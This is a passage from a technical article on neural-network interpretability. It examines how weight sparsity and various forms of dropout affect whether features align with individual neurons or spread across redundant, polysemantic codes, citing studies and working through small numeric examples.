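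The constraint also affected the residual stream, where ReLU can't explain a preference for particular coordinates. When the researchers forced more weights to zero, more of the stream's activations were close to zero. A layer with few nonzero weights can read only a few coordinates of the stream, which favours putting related information on the same coordinates.

Part of the reduction in circuit size follows directly from the constraint, because a model with fewer connections has fewer to include in a circuit. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually. The fraction is far higher than in the ordinary models used for comparison, which included Pythia-70m, a small language model. Each weight connects one stored coordinate to another,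 so this result would be surprising if the coordinates were arbitrary mixtures of features.

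## Dropout: whether it spreads features over neurons or concentrates them

At each training step, dropout sets each activation in a layer, not the weights, to zero independently with some probability, often one half. It divides the remaining activations by the probability of keeping a neuron, so that the average stays the same. After training, all neurons stay on. Dropout could equally be expected to spread each feature over many neurons, so that the feature survives the loss of some of them, or to give each feature its own neuron, so that losing a neuron damages only one feature.

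### Deletion depends on the basis

In the earlier photograph, fur is 0.8 and grass is 0.3. If each feature has its own neuron, deleting the first neuron removes the fur and leaves the grass intact. After the 45-degree rotation, the activations are 0.35 and 0.78, and deleting the first neuron leaves (0, 0.78). Reversing the rotation then gives 0.55 for both fur and grass (before any rescaling), so both features are still present but have the wrong values.

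The next layer can't undo this difference, even if the network has no activation function. Only reordering the neurons, or multiplying each by a non-zero number, has the same effect whether it is done before or after a random deletion. Dropout therefore satisfies the weak form of the claim for neuron axes in a linear network, where convolution does not.

### The penalty in a linear network

In *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018) worked out which orientation dropout favors in a linear network with one hidden layer. Neuron i has input weights vᵢ and output weights uᵢ, so the network computes Σ uᵢ(vᵢ·x). Dropout keeps each neuron with probability θ and multiplies its contribution by bᵢ/θ, where bᵢ is 1 if the neuron is kept and 0 if not.

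1. The factor bᵢ/θ has a mean of 1, so the average output doesn't change.
2. Its variance is (1 − θ)/θ. Call this λ. Keeping half the neurons gives λ = 1, and keeping 90% gives 0.11.
3. The deletions are independent, so their variances add up. The expected squared error rises by λ Σ ‖uᵢ‖² times the average of (vᵢ·x)².
4. If the inputs are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1, that average is ‖vᵢ‖².

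Training with dropout therefore minimises the ordinary error plus

λ Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖².

Dropout penalises the square of each neuron's product ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖, so splitting a neuron into copies that share its output reduces the penalty. A neuron whose product is 4 adds 16λ, while two copies with products of 2 add 8λ in total. Weight decay, with every neuron scaled to minimise it, penalises the products without squaring them, so splitting a neuron doesn't change the penalty.

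The smallest experiment in the study uses a network with one input, one output and two hidden neurons, which has to double its input. Each neuron has the same weight going in and coming out. Without dropout, every pair of weights on the circle w₁² + w₂² = 2 doubles the input perfectly. With dropout, the only solutions lie on the diagonals, where the two weights have equal size, so the network splits its one feature evenly between the two neurons.

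With more dimensions, dropout can work against alignment. Suppose a tied autoencoder (one whose decoder reuses the encoder's weights) has two neurons on perpendicular principal axes, with squared weight lengths of 4 and 2. Because uᵢ = vᵢ, the penalty is λ(4² + 2²) = 20λ. Rotating the weights by 45 degrees leaves the function unchanged but gives both neurons a squared length of 3, so the penalty falls to λ(3² + 3²) = 18λ. This is the lowest penalty any rotation can give, because two numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal. For a rotation by angle φ, the penalty is λ(18 + 2cos²2φ), which is highest when the neurons lie on the principal axes.

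Mianjy and colleagues prove that some rotation always equalises the neurons of a tied autoencoder, and that every local minimum is equalised, however low the dropout rate. The best solutions of untied networks are equalised too. In their larger experiment, with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and 20 or 80 hidden neurons, the products ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖ became equal during training, and did so sooner when λ was larger. With r hidden neurons, the penalty at the optimum is λ/r times the square of the sum of the whole network's singular values. Like weight decay, this penalty favours few directions, but it spreads them over all the hidden neurons.

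Neurons can be equal without mixing features, though. If the two squared lengths had both been 3 to begin with, every rotation would have had the same penalty, 18λ. In wider layers, many rotations can equalise the neurons, since equalising 100 neurons imposes 99 conditions and a rotation in 100 dimensions has 4,950 angles. Dropout therefore rules out orientations that load the strongest directions onto a few neurons, but it does not distinguish among the many that remain.

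### Nested dropout

Deleting neurons in a different pattern reverses the preference. *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (Rippel, Gelbart and Adams, 2014) introduced nested dropout, which draws a random number b and deletes every neuron after the b-th. The first neuron is always kept, and each later neuron is kept less often than the one before it.

Suppose the data have variances of 4 and 2 along two perpendicular directions, and an autoencoder encodes them with a rotation and decodes them with its reverse. With both neurons present, every rotation reconstructs the data perfectly. When the second neuron is missing, a code aligned with the principal axes loses a variance of 2, while a code turned by 45 degrees loses 3. Aligning the code with the principal axes therefore gives the lowest expected error for any nonzero probability of deleting the second neuron.

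Rippel and colleagues prove that, for an autoencoder with a linear decoder, every optimal solution under nested dropout is also optimal without dropout. If the weights must also be orthonormal (perpendicular and of length 1), there is only one optimal solution, in which each neuron represents one principal direction, in order of variance. The proof requires every value of b to have nonzero probability.

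The later neurons learn slowly, a problem that *σ-PCA* (2023) also points out. b is usually drawn from a geometric distribution, so the chance of being present shrinks by a constant factor from each neuron to the next. If the factor is 0.9, the fiftieth neuron takes part in only 0.6% of training steps. Rippel and colleagues suggest freezing the early neurons once they have converged. Bao and colleagues replaced the random deletions with their average effect, which removes the noise, but this too became inefficient with many neurons.

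Ordinary dropout treats all neurons alike and makes them equal, while nested dropout ranks them by treating them unequally. Similarly, weight decay picks out principal directions only when each neuron has its own penalty strength.

### When activations cannot be negative

The third step of the derivation doesn't require linear neurons. If ReLU neurons feed straight into a linear output, and dropout deletes only those neurons, the penalty is exactly

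λ Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖² · (average of hᵢ²),

where hᵢ is the activation of neuron i. This is a penalty on squared activations, weighted by how strongly the output uses each neuron. Combined with non-negative activations, such a penalty was the basis of the energy argument for alignment in the previous section.

In the example used there, with two independent variables, dropout concentrates features on neurons. The penalty is 0.667λ if each variable has its own neuron and 1.167λ after a 45-degree rotation. Among linear codes that recover both variables exactly from two non-negative neurons, only those with one variable per neuron reach 0.667λ. Shrinking the activations doesn't lower the penalty, because the output weights would have to grow to match.

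Spare neurons remove the preference, as they did for activation energy. With four neurons, the network can lower the penalty to 0.167λ by storing the positive and negative parts of the centred variables in separate neurons. The penalty is the same whether or not the network mixes the variables first.

In deeper networks neither calculation is reliable. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (Helmbold and Long, 2017) gives a small network in which the penalty is negative. The network has inputs of 1 and −1, two ReLU neurons and one output. All its weights are 1, and the target is 8. Without dropout, the inputs cancel, so the output is 0 and the squared error is 64. When dropout deletes inputs and neurons with probability 1/2, it sometimes removes the second input but keeps the first, and the average squared error falls to 54. Deleting inputs to a ReLU changes its average output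 as well as the variance, which the formula doesn't account for.

Helmbold and Long also question the common view that dropout discourages co-adaptation, in which neurons come to depend on one another. They prove that dropout can produce negative weights even when the correct output is just the sum of the inputs. Such weights are useful only in combination with others, so they are arguably a form of co-adaptation.

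### Redundant codes

For nonlinear networks, *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) treats dropout as noise on a communication line. Suppose a layer can carry an amount of information C, and dropout erases a fraction D of its neurons. A code without redundancy loses that fraction at every layer, so about C(1 − D)ᴺ remains after N layers. A redundant code can repair the damage at each layer, so about C(1 − D) remains throughout. With 20% dropout and five layers, about a third of the capacity remains without redundancy, compared with about 80% with it.

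They conclude that dropout discourages monosemantic codes, in which losing a neuron means losing its feature. But a network can be redundant without mixing features, by giving each feature several neurons of its own. Mixing features in the same neurons improves the chance of recovering them after some neurons are deleted. Suppose four neurons store two features, f and g, and dropout deletes half of the neurons on average.

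| Code | The four neurons | Chance that both features survive |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | f, f, g, g | 56% |
| Mixtures | f, g, f + g, f − g | 69% |

Any two neurons of the mixed code are enough to recover both features, whereas the copied code loses a feature if dropout removes both of that feature's neurons. However, the next layer has to detect which neurons are missing to use the right combination, and a fixed linear readout can't do this. If f and g are independent and equally strong, and all four neurons contribute equally, Mianjy and colleagues' penalty is the same for both codes. The case for polysemantic neurons is weaker than the case for redundancy because it depends on later layers learning nonlinear error correction.

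Marshall and Kirchner found some evidence of error correction. After training with dropout, a very deep autoencoder no longer lost information exponentially from layer to layer. In an image autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10, raising the dropout rate generally made the variance of the activations fall off faster from one principal direction to the next, as expected of a redundant code. But a rotation leaves those variances unchanged, so they can't be used to distinguish copies from mixtures or to determine whether features align with neuron axes.

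Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) measured redundancy between neurons more directly in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*. They trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons either to copy one of two input bits or to report whether the bits differed. They then split the information that pairs of neurons carry about the next layer into information that either neuron provides alone (redundancy), information unique to one of them, and information available only from both together. Dropout increased redundancy in both tasks. In the copying task, networks trained with dropout kept working until more than half of their neurons had been removed. In the comparison task, they still failed quickly when the neurons that were most informative in combination were removed.

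### Fewer features, yet more mixing

If dropout makes neurons polysemantic, it might seem to increase superposition as well. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found the opposite. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and calculated each learned feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. The effective number of features is

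F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four features with equal shares give F = 4, but shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give F = 2.6. They define superposition as F exceeding the number of neurons.

The networks had a hidden width of 16, 32, 64 or 128 and solved three parity tasks, each of which was to determine whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even. As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.9, the effective number of features fell steadily, by up to 50%, with the largest drop in the narrow networks.

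Bereska and colleagues suggest that redundancy uses up capacity, because a layer of fixed width has room for fewer features if each one needs several neurons to survive. The mixed code in the table shows how this fits with the coding argument. It stores two features in four neurons, so it has no superposition, yet two of its neurons respond to both features. Without dropout, the same four neurons could hold four features, one each. Dropout can therefore make neurons more polysemantic while reducing the number of features.

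That explanation is plausible but untested. Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so the networks may have had fewer features partly because they had learned less of the task. Rotating a layer should leave F essentially unchanged, because the sparse autoencoder can rotate with it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether single neurons became more mixed. The researchers describe the result as exploratory.

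### Accidental sharing and sparse firing

Features can also come to share a neuron by accident. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) shows with theory and experiments that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Random starting weights sometimes assign two features to the same neuron, and training then strengthens the overlap. If 100 features each start out strongest in one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs will start in the same neuron. Lecomte and colleagues name regularisation and noise in the neurons as possible causes of this sharing. It gives no protection, unlike the sharing in Marshall and Kirchner's account, and different starting weights would have produced different pairs.

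Other work links noise to more selective neurons. *Adversarial Dropout for Supervised and Semi-supervised Learning* (2017) cites an early finding that dropout makes hidden activations sparse, and compares sparsity with and without dropout in an autoencoder of 256 ReLU neurons. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues report that networks trained to handle random noise develop neurons that fire rarely and specialise in high-variance features of the data. Dropout might have a similar effect, and one possible reason is that a neuron adds nothing to the penalty on squared activations for inputs on which it is silent. But a neuron that fires rarely can still be polysemantic, for example if it fires only for bathtubs and yellow dogs.

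According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model's neurons comes from rotated features, how much from redundancy due to training noise, and how much from limited capacity.

### An image classifier trained without dropout

Zhou and colleagues made the most direct comparison using labelled concepts. They trained a second version of their scene-recognition AlexNet without dropout and counted the channels in its last convolutional layer that matched a concept. The version without dropout had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors than the standard one, and its accuracy was 49.2%, compared with 50.0%.

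This comparison is weak evidence that dropout leads individual channels to detect objects. AlexNet uses dropout only in its fully connected layers, which come after the layer where the researchers counted detectors. Dropout never deleted a convolutional channel in either network, so it could affect the channels only indirectly, through gradients from the later layers. The networks also differed in the kind of concept their channels detected, and the less accurate one may simply have learned fewer high-level features. Rotating the channels of both networks would have shown whether their alignment differed, but the comparison didn't include that control.

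### Where the deletions happen

Which axes dropout singles out depends on which coordinates it drops together. If it multiplies every coordinate in a group by the same zero or one, it does not single out any basis within that group.

| What dropout deletes | What it singles out |
|---|---|
| Single neurons after an activation function | neuron axes |
| Whole channels, at every position of an image | channel axes |
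| All channels at one position | positions |
| Single attention weights | pairs of positions |
| Whole attention heads | heads, as blocks |
| Single coordinates of the residual stream | the stream's axes |
| Whole layers | no axes |

Dropout on attention weights can't push features onto value coordinates, because a head and its rotated version give the same output whichever weights are deleted. In the earlier example of one query and two tokens, suppose dropout removes the attention to token B. The original head then outputs 0.73 × 5 × 1 = 3.65. In the head with rotated values, token A contributes 0.73 × (3, 4), and the output weights (−1, 2) again give 3.65. Dropping whole heads encourages the network to store information in more than one head, which might contribute to the redundancy that pruning studies find, but it also doesn't favor any basis within a head.

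Dropout on single coordinates of the residual stream matters for axis alignment because it breaks the stream's rotation symmetry during training, much as Adam does, although one can still rotate the finished model without changing its output. Its effect on outliers is uncertain. Dropping a coordinate with an activation of 20 causes 400 times as much squared error as dropping one with an activation of 1, if later layers weight both equally. Training could reduce this error by shrinking either the large activation or the weights that later layers apply to it.

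In convolutional layers, deleting single activations disrupts the network less than deleting whole channels. Neighbouring positions in a channel often hold similar values, so the next filter can partly recover a missing value from its neighbours. If the whole channel is deleted, any redundant copy of its information has to be in other channels.

### Dropout in current language models

Dropout probably didn't cause the axes found in recent large language models, because developers have largely stopped using it in pretraining. It is mainly meant to prevent overfitting when a network sees the same examples repeatedly, and even the largest language models typically train on each text no more than once, as *No Train No Gain* (2023) notes. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) proposed using no dropout in the first pass through the data and increasing it with each repetition.

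*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes a recent trend of leaving dropout out of very large training runs, and tests the effect. Models trained without dropout predicted text better and did better on tests of grammar and, after fine-tuning, on question answering. Models that used dropout only early in training still did worse than those that never used it.

The study found that, at sufficient scale, models trained without dropout were easier to edit with MEND, a method for changing what a model has stored. The researchers suspect that dropout makes a model keep several independent copies of a fact, so editing one copy leaves the others in place. That would agree with the increase in redundancy that Proca and colleagues measured in networks of 20 hidden neurons, but the editing test doesn't show whether the copies are stored in single neurons or in mixtures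 of them.
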